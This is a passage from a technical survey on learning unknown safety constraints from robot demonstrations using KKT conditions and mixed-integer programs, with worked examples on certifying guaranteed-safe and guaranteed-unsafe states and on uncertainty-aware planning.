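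The same difficulty arises in bilevel optimization, where the constraints of one problem include the KKT conditions of another. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that a large enough M exists for linear problems with a bounded feasible region. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that deciding whether a given M is large enough is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist. The same paper shows that an algorithm can efficiently compute a valid M, though possibly one much larger than necessary. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (2018) warns that power-system researchers use this technique widely and that choosing M properly needs more research. None of these results applies directly to constraint learning. A useful practical check is to double M and see whether the answers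 change, though unchanged answers don't prove that M is large enough.

### A point beside the box

The switch zₙ marks the face that keeps a point outside, and qₙ marks a face whose multiplier may be nonzero. The encoding doesn't require these to be the same face, so it is slightly looser than the KKT conditions it represents.

In the version of the example where the left side, right side and top of the obstacle are all unknown, one candidate is a block from x = 1.2 to x = 1.6 with its top at height 2. The waypoint (1, 1) lies to the left of this block without touching it, so the block cannot be the reason for the detour, but the inequalities still accept it. The waypoint counts as outside the block because it is left of the left side, and the multiplier of 4 comes from the top. The only condition on the top is that the waypoint is not above it, and the waypoint is 1 unit below. A point beside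 a box can therefore carry the multiplier of the box's top if it is level with the top or below it.

This relaxation doesn't compromise safety, because every θ that satisfies the exact KKT conditions, including the true one, also satisfies the looser inequalities. But some false values satisfy them too, so the learner can certify fewer states. For instance, the exact conditions imply that an obstacle lies directly under the detour's waypoint, while the looser ones also allow it to be to one side.

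Further linear inequalities could close the gap without additional switches by requiring that, when a face has vₙ = 1, its own depth is zero and no other depth is negative. The point would then lie on the face itself, not just on the hyperplane that contains it.

### Edges with an unknown slope

The MILP represents the products exactly because θ only shifts the faces. If θ can also rotate them, their gradients become unknown, and the stationarity condition contains products of two continuous unknowns. No set of linear inequalities can represent such a product exactly.

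Chou and colleagues consider constraints that are affine in θ, meaning that for any fixed state, g is a constant plus a weighted sum of the unknowns. A round obstacle is an example. If its centre (a, b) and radius r are unknown, then

g = r² − (x − a)² − (y − b)² = (r² − a² − b²) + 2ax + 2by − x² − y².

This is affine in a, b and the combination r² − a² − b², which can serve as the third unknown. The gradient, (2a − 2x, 2b − 2y), still depends on the centre.

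The relaxation replaces the whole vector μ∇g with a new unknown vector ℓ. A switch forces ℓ to be zero unless the constraint is tight, in which case ℓ can be any vector within fixed bounds. This loses no information at states where the multiplier is zero. At states where the constraint is tight, which are the informative ones, the learner can still infer that the boundary passes through the state, but not which way it faces.

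The constructed example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the strip has known sides but its top may slope, so that near the waypoint

g = θ + a(x − 1) − y, with a between −1 and 1.

Here θ is the height of the top at x = 1 and a is its slope. The gradient is (a, −1), so at the waypoint (1, 1) the exact stationarity condition is

(0, 4) + μ(a, −1) = (0, 0).

The second component gives μ = 4, and the first then gives a = 0. A sloping top would give the constraint gradient a horizontal component, and the cost gradient has none to balance it. Complementary slackness gives θ = 1. The obstacle is fully determined, and everything below y = 1 inside the strip is certainly unsafe.

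In the relaxed problem, stationarity reads (0, 4) + ℓ = (0, 0). The solution is ℓ = (0, −4), and because ℓ is not zero, the constraint must be tight and θ = 1. But a no longer appears in the equation, so it can take any value between −1 and 1. A state is certainly unsafe only if it lies below every one of these lines, and the certainly unsafe region shrinks to

y < 1 − |x − 1|.

At the sides of the strip, it reaches a height of only 0.5, and a quarter of the obstacle's area above the ground becomes uncertain. For the same reason, a ceiling at height 1 would be a feasible explanation of the detour in the relaxed problem, although the exact sign condition rules it out. Like the looser encoding of the box, the relaxation reduces coverage without compromising safety.

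More data can make up for the loss. Suppose a second detour runs from (0.25, 0) to (2.25, 0) through (1.25, 1). It touches the same edge at another point, so even the relaxed conditions give θ + 0.25a = 1. The other detour gives θ = 1, so a must be 0. The learner now finds the edge from two points of contact, as in Papadimitriou and Li's method, but without being given the states that touch it.

A tighter relaxation is also possible. Let ℓ₁, the first component of ℓ, stand for the product μa. Since a is at most 1 and μ is at most M, the product (1 − a)(M − μ) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

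M − μ − aM + ℓ₁ ≥ 0,

which is linear in the unknowns. With ℓ₁ = 0 and μ = 4 it implies a ≤ 1 − 4/M, and starting from 1 + a in the same way gives a ≥ −1 + 4/M. Such inequalities are called McCormick envelopes. With M = 5 they confine the slope to between −0.2 and 0.2, but with M = 100 only to between −0.96 and 0.96. They are useful only if the learner has a good upper limit on the multiplier, which is hard to get.

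The remaining option is to keep the products and use a solver that can handle them. In their later paper on uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues class this problem as a mixed-integer bilinear program, bilinear because it contains products of two unknowns. Solving it recovers θ itself, but such programs are in general harder to solve than MILPs.

### What the learner can recover

How θ enters the formula matters more than the shape of the constraint. If θ is only an offset, the boundary may be curved and the problem is still an exact MILP, because the recorded states are known numbers and the solver never has to work with the curve itself. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with

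g = 2(x⁴ + y⁴) − 5(x³ + y³) + 5(x − 1)³ + 5(y + 1)³ − θ,

whose safe set for the true value, θ = 2, is a nonconvex region with a narrow waist. The point (1, 0) is on its boundary. If a demonstration presses against the boundary there, the learner inserts the coordinates and obtains 2 − θ = 0 for complementary slackness and the constant vector (−7, 15) for the gradient. No power of x or y reaches the solver. With two demonstrations, Chou and colleagues recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

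Curved boundaries make it harder to later certify a whole region around a state at once. To classify a single state, the learner again inserts its coordinates. To certify a region, the solver has to search over the states in it, so x and y become unknowns and their powers return. Chou and colleagues therefore restrict region certification to flat faces with unknown offsets.

| How the unknowns enter | Example | Recovers θ | Classifies single states | Certifies whole regions at once |
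|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets, flat faces | boxes with unknown sides | yes | yes | yes |
| Offsets, curved faces | the quartic constraint; a disc with known centre and unknown radius | yes | yes | no |
| Affine, relaxed | an edge with unknown slope; a disc with unknown centre | not in general | yes | no |

"Recovers θ" means the solver returns a value that satisfies the exact KKT conditions, though it may be one of many such values. In the relaxed case, the returned θ may not satisfy the exact conditions, so Chou and colleagues use the relaxation only to classify states.

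Some formulas are not affine in their unknowns even after relabelling, for instance when θ contains both the angle of a rotated box and the positions of its sides. The inverse problem is then a general mixed-integer nonlinear program. The KKT conditions still apply, but solvers for these programs are slower, and a solver that searches only for local solutions cannot prove that a problem has no solution.

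## Extracting guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe states and planning with them

The MILP returns one θ, but a robot that works in the same space needs to know which states it may enter. Different values of θ in the consistent set F can give different answers, and the learner can rely on an answer only where they all agree. This defines two sets:

- the guaranteed-safe set, Gₛ = {p : g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F}
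- the guaranteed-unsafe set, Gᵤ = {p : g(p, θ) > 0 for every θ in F}

Gₛ is the intersection of the safe sets S(θ) over all θ in F, and Gᵤ is the intersection of the unsafe sets A(θ). All other states are undecided, because they are safe under some θ in F and unsafe under another. Zhang and colleagues point out that Gᵤ is therefore not everything outside Gₛ. A state may be safe even if the learner cannot prove that it is.

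In the constructed example, suppose both sides and the top of the obstacle are unknown and the only demonstration is the detour through (1, 1). The top must then be at height 1, the left side between x = 0 and x = 1, and the right side between x = 1 and x = 2. No consistent obstacle covers a state at height 1 or above, or one with x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 2, so these states are guaranteed safe. Below height 1, the consistent obstacles share only the vertical line x = 1, which has no area. The rest of the region below height 1 between x = 0 and x = 2 is undecided. Adding the demonstrations through (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) leaves only one consistent obstacle and no undecided states.

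Suppose the learner skipped these sets and planned with whichever θ the solver returned. After the single detour, that θ could describe a post from x = 0.9 to x = 1.1. A plan could then pass just to the left of the post, through (0.7, 0.5), and hit the true obstacle, which runs from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5. The solver could equally well return a block from x = 0 to x = 2. The planner would then avoid the true obstacle but treat the free state (0.2, 0.5) as blocked.

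Here the learner could be cautious by choosing the widest consistent obstacle, but F doesn't always have a largest member. For example, the straight path through (1, 3) is consistent with a tall obstacle to the left or right of x = 1. Any box that covered both places would also cover the recorded waypoint, so no single θ in F makes the planner avoid both.

### Testing a single state

F usually contains infinitely many values, so the learner can't check a state against each of them. Chou and colleagues instead look for a counterexample. To test a state p, they solve the inverse problem twice, each time with one extra condition:

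- Force p to be unsafe by adding g(p, θ) > 0. If no θ and multipliers satisfy all the conditions, p is guaranteed safe.
- Force p to be safe by adding g(p, θ) ≤ 0. If there is no solution, p is guaranteed unsafe.

If both problems have a solution, p is undecided, and the solver has returned two constraints that disagree about it.

We can run this query on the state (1, 0.5) in the version of the example where only the height θ is unknown. For this state,

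g(p, θ) = min(0.5, 0.5, θ − 0.5),

which is positive exactly when θ > 0.5. The detour through (1, 1) requires θ = 1. Forcing the state to be unsafe is consistent with that, but forcing it to be safe requires θ ≤ 0.5, which contradicts it. The state is therefore guaranteed unsafe, although no recording enters the obstacle.

If the learner has only the straight path through (1, 3), F is the interval from 0 to 3. An obstacle of height 0.2 leaves (1, 0.5) free and one of height 2 covers it, so that state is undecided. The state (1, 3.5) is guaranteed safe, because an obstacle that covered it would also cover the recorded waypoint (1, 3).

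Solvers don't accept strict inequalities such as g > 0, so it is safest to use g ≥ 0, which at worst leaves a state on the boundary undecided. The learner should also check beforehand that F is not empty. If the demonstrations contradict one another, both problems are infeasible for every state, and a planner that ran only the test for safety would treat the whole space as safe.

### Certifying a region

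Testing states one at a time can never cover a continuous space. Chou and colleagues therefore extend the query to a whole neighbourhood of p, in a step they call volume extraction. The solver now chooses a second state q along with θ and the multipliers, and it solves

minimize ε

subject to

- the KKT conditions of every demonstration
- |qᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i
- g(q, θ) > 0

The smallest possible ε is the distance from p to the nearest state that is unsafe under some consistent θ. Every state closer than that is guaranteed safe. Distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, so the certified region is a box centred on p. To certify a box of unsafe states, the learner replaces the last condition with g(q, θ) ≤ 0.

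With only the straight path, F is the interval from 0 to 3, so the obstacle could reach at most height 3, which is 1 below the point (1, 4). The learner therefore gets ε = 1 and can certify the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 3 ≤ y ≤ 5 as safe. With the detour instead, the learner can certify a box of unsafe states around (1, 0.5). The nearest states that might be safe are 0.5 away, at the sides and the top, so the box covers exactly the part of the obstacle above the ground.

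A box stops growing when it meets an undecided state in any direction. Around (1, 3.1), for instance, the half-width is only 0.1, even though everything above is safe. The learner therefore has to repeat the calculation from many centres. Some formulas allow shortcuts. If the obstacle is a single axis-aligned box, any candidate that covers two states also covers the rectangle between them, so a few guaranteed-unsafe states can be enough to prove that a large region is unsafe.

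The solver must finish the minimization or report a proven lower bound on ε. If it stops early without one, its best solution gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest possibly unsafe state, so there may be a closer one.

Zhang and colleagues also use volume extraction on the parameters, to reject whole regions of parameter space that are incompatible with the demonstrations. In the detour example, the consistent height nearest to a guess of θ = 3 is 1, which is a distance of 2 away. The learner can therefore reject every height strictly between 1 and 5 after solving one problem.

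### Why the answers are reliable

The guarantee has a short proof. Write θ* for the true constraint parameter.

1. Every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions under θ* with some multipliers, so θ* is in F.
2. If p is in Gₛ, every θ in F marks p safe. This includes θ*, so p really is safe.
3. If p is in Gᵤ, every θ in F marks p unsafe. This again includes θ*, so p really is unsafe.

Both sets are therefore conservative, meaning that Gₛ lies inside the true safe set and Gᵤ lies inside the true unsafe set. The proof holds even when the demonstrations are few or uninformative, though Gₛ and Gᵤ are then small.

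*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) learned a guaranteed subset of the unsafe set before the KKT approach was developed. It sampled trajectories with lower cost than the demonstrated ones and treated them as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues later proved the KKT version of this guarantee for several interacting robots, where the sets contain joint trajectories instead of single states.

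The proof also covers relaxations, such as the one in the tilted-edge example, because they only add values to F. The true θ* stays in F, and Gₛ and Gᵤ can only shrink, since a state must now be safe under more values of θ to belong to Gₛ, or unsafe under more values to belong to Gᵤ.

Approximations that shrink F don't have this protection. If the learner drew 100 random values from F and p was safe under all of them, θ* could still be a value it hadn't drawn, and p could be unsafe under θ*.

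### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends entirely on θ* being in F. Several premises have to hold for that:

- The formula for g is correct. Suppose the learner believes that the obstacle's sides are at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but they are really at 0.3 and 1.7. The detour still gives θ = 1, and the learner certifies (0.4, 0.5) as safe although it is inside the obstacle.
- The demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. Take a shelf that is known to be 1 unit thick and really extends from height 0 to height 1. A cautious demonstrator passes 0.2 above it. The learner places the shelf between 0.2 and 1.2 and certifies (1, 0.1), a state inside the real shelf, as safe.
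- The cost and the dynamics are correct. If a drone climbs to get a better view and the assumed cost leaves this out, the learner explains the climb by an obstacle that doesn't exist. The error can also hide a real obstacle. A learner that allows for only one box of known size will put it under the climb and certify the rest of the space, including the place where the real box stands.
- M is large enough, and the solver has really proved infeasibility. If M is too small, it can exclude θ*, as it did for the 12-unit-wide box. A solver that runs out of time without finding a solution has proved nothing.

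The second premise includes the regularity condition, which Qiu and colleagues state explicitly.

Chou and colleagues' method needs the dynamics equations in closed form, not just a simulator, because the stationarity condition contains the gradients of the dynamics. They name this as a shortcoming compared with earlier sampling-based methods.

Some of these errors make F empty, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong. But in all the cases just described, F may contain a plausible θ, and the learner's certificates look the same as they would if the premises held.

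### Using the answers in a planner

A planner can use these results by working from a map that the learner computes beforehand or by sending queries while it plans.

The learner builds the map by running volume extraction from many centres and storing the certified boxes. Checking whether a state lies in a stored box takes only a few comparisons, so the planner can do it very often. A plan is guaranteed safe if all its states lie in certified safe boxes. If two successive states share a box and the robot moves between them in a straight line, that line is safe too, because a box is convex. If no route fits within the safe boxes, the planner can instead avoid only the certified unsafe boxes. Chou and colleagues note that this ensures only that the trajectory is not definitely unsafe.

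Sending queries during planning avoids the map but takes longer per state. It is the natural choice for curved constraints, whose regions the learner can't certify all at once. Chou and colleagues demonstrate this on a robot arm that moves a heavy object near some glassware. The centre of mass of the arm's hand has to stay outside an elliptical cylinder around the glasses. In the horizontal plane, the true constraint is

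0.5x² + 2y² − 2.2y + 0.505 > 0,

which describes the outside of an ellipse centred at (0, 0.55), with half-widths of about 0.45 and 0.22. The gradient depends on the unknown parameters, so Chou and colleagues used the relaxed KKT conditions. Two demonstrations were enough for the queries to classify every state correctly, with none left undecided.

They then replaced the collision checker in STOMP, a standard trajectory optimizer, with the query. A query took 0.073 seconds on average, and the two plans they show took 2 and 6 minutes. If queries took up nearly all of that time, the planner made roughly 1,600 for the first plan and 4,900 for the second. Chou and colleagues suggest starting each query from the solution of an earlier one, because STOMP tends to test states close to those it has already tried.

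Querying during planning is practical only when queries are this fast. In the bartender task, a query took 16.4 seconds on average, so 1,600 queries would take more than seven hours. For that task, Chou and colleagues extracted volumes beforehand and gave them to the planner.

Qiu and colleagues plan with a single recovered θ but keep the robot further away than θ requires. If the recovered clearance is d and the robot may stray from its planned position by up to r, the plan must keep a distance of at least d + r. They also illustrate an additional margin for errors in the constraint itself. In a task where two arms pull a rope past an obstacle, they shifted the tracked points by up to 5 mm and increased the recovered clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 cm. Part of this increase is based on assumed constants because the true ones were not available.

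In 1,000 simulated trials with a car and 1,000 with a robot arm, every plan by Qiu and colleagues avoided the obstacle. In simulated trials with a rope, the rope avoided it in 92 of 100. The margins allow for errors in measured and predicted positions, but not for other values of θ that fit the demonstrations equally well. This omission matters little when contact with the constraint fixes the one number the planner needs, but it would matter a great deal for an obstacle with a side that no demonstration has touched.

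### Planning when too little is certain

The demonstrations often leave so many states undecided that the guaranteed-safe set is tiny or disconnected and contains no route to the goal. In their paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues therefore let the robot enter undecided states, but they calculate how likely each plan is to violate the constraint. As the robot moves, it uses sensor measurements to rule out some of the possible constraints, then replans.

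This requires an explicit description of F, which the queries avoided. Chou and colleagues assume that the unsafe set is a union of boxes. Since F then consists of boxes too, an algorithm can extract it one box at a time. A box of parameters has a centre θ and a half-width sᵢ for each unknown, and the KKT conditions have to hold everywhere inside it. For a linear condition a · θ ≤ b, this requirement becomes

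a · θ + Σᵢ |aᵢ| sᵢ ≤ b,

because the worst point of the box is the corner that lies furthest in the direction of a. This one inequality replaces infinitely many. The multipliers don't cause difficulty either. If an unknown side can vary within the box, the recorded state can't be touching it for every value, so its multiplier must be zero throughout.

The solver finds the largest box that meets these conditions, removes it from the search and looks for the next one, until nothing is left. Chou and colleagues prove that the boxes cover all of F and that the search ends after finitely many steps. For other kinds of constraint they use zonotopes, shapes that are built from line segments and can be slanted. The search might then never end, but if it ends, the zonotopes cover all of F.

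Chou and colleagues then assign probabilities by taking a prior distribution over θ, setting it to zero outside F and rescaling the rest. They mostly use a uniform prior, so the probability that a plan is safe is the fraction of F's volume containing values of θ for which every state in the plan is safe.

In the example with three unknown numbers and one detour, the left side is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right side anywhere between 1 and 2. The state (0.2, 0.5) is unsafe if the left side is to the left of 0.2, which has a probability of 20%. Any obstacle that covers (0.1, 0.5) also covers (0.2, 0.5), so a plan that visits both states is no riskier than one that visits only (0.2, 0.5). If we treated the two states as independent, we would get a probability of safety of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% instead of the correct 80%. Measuring volumes in F accounts for such dependencies.

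Now let a planner choose the waypoint for a new path from (0, 0) to (2, 0), with the same cost as before and the constraint applied only to the waypoint. The cheapest options at three levels of risk are:

| Waypoint | Cost | Probability of safety | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| (0.2, 0) | 3.28 | 80% | 4.1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 50% | 5 |

Chou and colleagues offer three ways to choose a plan. The user can set a maximum risk and ask for the lowest-cost plan within it. With a limit of 20%, this gives the waypoint (0.2, 0). The planner can also find the safest plan, or minimize the cost divided by the probability of safety. Both of these favour the detour here. Dividing by the probability is one particular way to trade cost against risk, and it doesn't account for how much damage a violation would do.

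Because calculating the exact probability for every possible plan would be too slow, the planner chooses a trajectory together with a few boxes inside F that don't overlap, and it requires the trajectory to be safe for every θ in those boxes. Their total volume, as a share of F, is a lower bound on the probability of safety. For the waypoint (0.2, 0), one box is enough, with the left side between 0.2 and 1 and the right side between 1 and 2, and it makes up 80% of F. In more complicated cases, the boxes may miss some values of θ for which the plan is safe. Chou and colleagues prove that the plan still meets the user's risk limit, but its cost function value may be higher than necessary.

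This formulation needs fairly simple dynamics. For complex robots and constraints, Chou and colleagues draw a finite sample of θ and run a planner that searches a network of possible motions. These plans come with no guarantee, because their quality depends on which constraints were sampled.

The probabilities describe the learner's uncertainty under the chosen prior. They predict how often the robot will violate the constraint only if real obstacles follow that prior. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that gives more weight to large boxes, which produces wider detours from the same demonstrations.

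### Learning while moving

The learner removes every θ that is inconsistent with new sensor data about the constraint. Suppose the robot reaches (0.2, 0.5) and finds it free. The left side must then be between 0.2 and 1, and the probability that (0.3, 0.5) is unsafe falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the robot instead finds the state blocked, the left side must be between 0 and 0.2, and every state below the top from x = 0.2 to x = 1 becomes guaranteed unsafe.

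The planner can prepare contingency plans before the robot sets off. If F contains the true constraint, the robot can be surprised only at undecided states, so the plan needs to branch only there. Some combinations of free and blocked states are impossible and need no plan. For instance, if (0.2, 0.5) is free, (0.1, 0.5) can't be blocked. Preparing the plans in advance saves time during the task, but it assumes that the robot will not meet an obstacle outside the model.

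In one simulated test, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The weight limited how hard the motors could push. A single demonstration showed that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe and left the range up to 100 undecided. The quadrotor had only 30 time steps, too few for any plan to satisfy all the possible constraints. Chou and colleagues drew true constraints at random from F and counted violations on the way to the goal:

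| Planner | Average number of violations |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware | 0.54 |
| Samples constraints and obeys as many as it can | 1.30 |
| Avoids only guaranteed-unsafe states | 9.10 |

The initial plan was safe for 69.1% of F, and the first contingency plan for 54.9% of what remained after a violation. These figures and those for the later contingencies give an expected 0.52 violations, close to the observed 0.54. The distribution over 500,000 trials also closely matched the predicted one. This confirms that the method calculates probabilities correctly, but it can't show that the uniform prior is realistic, because the test constraints came from that prior.

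A second simulation had a quadrotor fly through a maze with a laser scanner that could see two metres. Five demonstrations had revealed that there were five obstacles but little about their size, which left 30 unknown numbers. Chou and colleagues added a rule that the quadrotor must see any undecided region before reaching it and still be able to brake in time, which prevents collisions even when the plan enters undecided space. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed within the guaranteed-safe set and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that often flew into a dead end. With suitable sensors and enough room to brake, the robot could therefore achieve a much lower cost than guaranteed-safe planning without accepting collisions. The braking calculation used a simplified model of the quadrotor, so the rule's reliability depends on how accurate that model is.

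The third test violated the assumption about unmodelled obstacles. A seven-jointed arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, and two demonstrations had partly revealed the shelf. On the way, the arm hit a box that was missing from the learner's model. Its sensors detected only that some point on the hand had made contact, so the learner added the condition that at least one of 300 points was unsafe. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the free space the arm had passed through and the contact, so F was empty. The learner therefore added a second box to its formula and planned again.

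The arm reached the goal after moving its joints through a total of 8.19 radians. A planner without demonstrations or the box formula needed 18.24 radians, and one that tried the shortest remaining route after each collision needed 143.31.

These updates can be slow. Processing the contact with the arm took 30 minutes, because the solver had to check which of the 300 points might have caused the contact. A laser scan of 30,000 points in the maze took only 1.4 seconds, because the scanner shows whether each point is free. To speed up the updates, Chou and colleagues suggest using fewer points, which loses some accuracy, and dividing the parameter space among several processors.

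## Assuming local or global optimality

The KKT conditions compare a demonstration only with nearby trajectories. If the demonstration has the lowest cost of any safe trajectory, the learner can also compare it with distant ones. Any trajectory that has a lower cost and satisfies the known constraints must violate the unknown constraint somewhere, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

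Chou and colleagues built a learning method on this inference in 2018, before they turned to the KKT conditions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) presents a second version for constraints whose formula is known but whose parameters are not. Both versions generate trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations, label them unsafe and search for a constraint that explains the labels. They do this on a computer, so the robot never has to carry out an unsafe motion.

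### Sampling cheaper trajectories

The one-waypoint example shows what the cheaper trajectories look like. A path from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (x, y) has the cost

c(x, y) = 2 + 2((x − 1)² + y²),

which depends only on the distance between the waypoint and (1, 0). The detour through (1, 1) costs 4, so the cheaper waypoints fill the disc of radius 1 around (1, 0).

A realistic trajectory has many waypoints, and the set of cheaper trajectories then has too many dimensions to search systematically. Chou and colleagues explore it at random with a technique called hit-and-run sampling:

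1. Start from the demonstration.
2. Choose a random direction in the space of trajectories.
3. Find the part of the line in that direction on which trajectories cost less than the demonstration and obey the known constraints.
4. Jump to a random point on that part, record the trajectory and repeat from there.

Suppose the first direction from (1, 1) is straight down. The line stays inside the disc until (1, −1), and the sampler might land on (1, −0.6). If the next direction is horizontal, the part of the line inside the disc runs from (0.2, −0.6) to (1.8, −0.6), and the next sample might be (0.4, −0.6). In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the disc.

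The difficulty of the third step depends on the problem. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the lower-cost trajectories form an ellipsoid, and the two ends of the line segment are the roots of a quadratic equation. For other convex costs, the sampler finds the ends with a numerical search. If the set of lower-cost trajectories is not convex, a line can enter and leave it several times. The sampler then tries a random point, and if that point is outside the set, it shortens the interval and tries again.

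To keep the trajectories physically possible, the sampler varies the controls and computes the resulting motion. In the 2019 version, a simulator can do this computation, so the learner doesn't need the equations of motion. Chou and colleagues used this to learn a forbidden region for a block that a simulated robot arm pushes across a table. The learner recovered most of the safe and unsafe sets from two demonstrations and misclassified nothing.

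Sampling can be slow when the dynamics are tightly constrained. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) explains that the set of trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstration is then thin, so the sampler can only take tiny steps and its samples stay close together. Sampling 300,000 trajectories took 11.5 minutes for a point robot that could move in any direction, but sampling 10,000 took two hours for a simple car.

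### Finding the unsafe states on a trajectory

A cheaper trajectory must be unsafe somewhere, but the learner doesn't know where. The 2018 method divides the constraint space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then solves an integer program:

find O(z) in {0, 1} for every cell z

such that

- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration
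- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each sampled trajectory

Suppose a sampled trajectory passes through cells A, B and C, and demonstrations have visited A and C. The first condition makes A and C safe, so B must be unsafe. If no demonstration had visited C, then B, C or both could be unsafe. The learner then finds the guaranteed-unsafe cells by running the usual query on one cell at a time.

Long trajectories carry little information. One that crosses ten cells of unknown status rules out only the maps in which all ten are safe, or one map in 1,024, while one that crosses a single unknown cell rules out half of all maps. Chou and colleagues therefore also resample short stretches of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. When only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be unsafe. This works if costs add up over time, because a lower-cost stretch then lowers the cost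 of the whole trajectory.

In a test on a five-by-five grid, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps, four demonstrations alone narrowed the possibilities to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories narrowed them to three. The remaining maps differ in two cells. Further demonstrations would not help, because no task has a lower-cost route that goes through just one of the two.

The grid method can't certify states deep inside an obstacle as unsafe. It can identify a state on a trajectory as unsafe only if all the others are known to be safe, so the unsafe state must be within one step of a safe one. It can certify a cell as safe only if a demonstration has visited it. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the dimension of the constraint, so a six-dimensional constraint with 20 divisions along each axis has 64 million cells.

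A grid that doesn't line up with the obstacle causes another problem. A partly safe cell may be marked unsafe, and the certified region can then extend past the true boundary. For a car that moves continuously, Chou and colleagues could only bound this error by 8.2 units, on a map about 8 units across. The actual errors were much smaller, although the learner marked some free cells as unsafe.

The 2019 method replaces the cells with the constraint parameter θ:

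find θ

such that

- g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every state p on each demonstration
- g(p, θ) > 0 for at least one state p on each sampled trajectory

If the unsafe set is a polytope, this becomes a MILP. The demonstrated states need the same switches as primal feasibility in the KKT version. Each state p on a sampled trajectory gets one new switch b, with

dₙ ≥ −M(1 − b) for every face n, and Σ b ≥ 1 over the states of the trajectory.

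Here dₙ is again the depth of p behind face n. If b = 1, the point must be behind every face and therefore inside the obstacle, and the sum ensures that each trajectory has at least one such point. The program contains no multipliers or gradients. If the demonstrations are imperfect and no θ fits all the samples, the learner can look for the θ that leaves the fewest sampled trajectories unexplained.

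A learner given the formula can certify states that no trajectory has visited. In one experiment with a U-shaped obstacle, the grid method certified only part of the obstacle as unsafe after eleven demonstrations. Given that the obstacle was a union of three boxes, the learner recovered it exactly from six of those demonstrations.

### A box with four unknown edges

To compare the two approaches, suppose the learner knows only that the obstacle is a single box with horizontal and vertical sides. All four edges are unknown, so θ = (left, right, bottom, top). The only demonstration is the detour from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (1, 1).

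A learner that assumes global optimality, called the global learner from here on, concludes that every waypoint in the disc of radius 1 around (1, 0) is unsafe. The unsafe box must contain this disc, so it covers at least the region from x = 0 to x = 2 and from y = −1 to y = 1. It can't extend further left, right or up without covering the start, the goal or the demonstrated waypoint. This fixes three edges exactly and puts the bottom edge at y = −1 or lower. The whole box (0, 2) × (−1, 1) is therefore guaranteed unsafe. This includes points near its corners, such as (0.1, 0.9), because any box that contains the disc also contains them, even though a path through (0.1, 0.9) would cost 5.24, more than the demonstration.

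The local learner, which uses the KKT conditions, can infer only that the top of the box is at height 1 and that the box lies directly under the waypoint. A box spanning x = 0.99 to 1.01 and y = 0.99 to 1 would explain the detour, and so would an even smaller one. No state lies inside all of the possible boxes, so no state is guaranteed unsafe. The learner can still certify that some states are safe, such as all those at height 1 or above.

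So far the global learner has had access to every waypoint with a lower objective value. With two samples, at (0.4, −0.6) and (1.5, 0.5), it can certify the rectangle that has them as opposite corners, which covers 30% of the box (0, 2) × (−1, 1). Each additional sample outside that rectangle enlarges it.

Further demonstrations can close the gap between the learners. Suppose the real obstacle is the box (0, 2) × (−1, 1), and the demonstrator also goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) underneath it, through (1, −1). From these two demonstrations, the global learner can infer all four edges. The local learner can infer only the top and bottom, so the box could still be arbitrarily narrow. A third path, from (1, −1) to (1, 1) through (0, 0), touches the left side and lets the local learner certify the left half of the box as unsafe. A fourth path, touching the right side, lets it certify the rest.

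Chou and colleagues (2020) show both situations with a simulated point robot. In one, a flat line under the middle of each path is enough to explain the demonstrations, so the local learner certifies no area, while the global learner certifies a large block. In the other, two separate lines would explain the demonstrations, but a single box has to span both, and the local learner recovers the whole obstacle.

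### What is learnable in the limit

Chou and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, assuming local optimality can never reveal more of the unsafe set than assuming global optimality. They call an unsafe state locally learnable if the local learner can certify it as unsafe from some (possibly infinite) set of locally optimal demonstrations, and globally learnable if the global learner can do so from some set of globally optimal demonstrations and lower-cost trajectories. Every locally learnable state is also globally learnable if both learners start with the same range Θ of possible parameters.

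A globally optimal demonstration is also locally optimal, so any θ that makes it globally optimal also satisfies the KKT conditions. The global learner's consistent set is therefore a subset of the local learner's. A learner can certify a state only if every θ in its consistent set classifies that state the same way, so the global learner can certify at least as many states. In the limit, both learners certify the same safe states, because some demonstration can pass through each of them.

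This proof gives both learners the same globally optimal demonstrations. For a single fixed task, a demonstration that is only locally optimal can reveal more than a globally optimal one, as with the strip of unknown height. The global learner infers from the globally optimal path through (0.5, 0) that the disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) is unsafe, so the height is at least 0.5. The local learner infers the exact height, 1, from the detour over the top.

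The global learner can also determine the height from a demonstration of a different task. The optimal route between (0, 0.9) and (2, 0.9) goes over the top, through (1, 1). All waypoints within 0.1 of (1, 0.9) are then unsafe, so the height is exactly 1.

But that conclusion requires infinitely many samples. If the highest sampled waypoint is at 0.97, the global learner can only narrow the height to between 0.97 and 1. The local learner obtains θ = 1 from one equation, because the stationarity condition accounts for all infinitesimal changes to the path at once. The theorem therefore gives little indication of which learner will do better with limited samples. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is far from complete in practice, especially with nonlinear dynamics.

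### When the demonstrator misses a cheaper route

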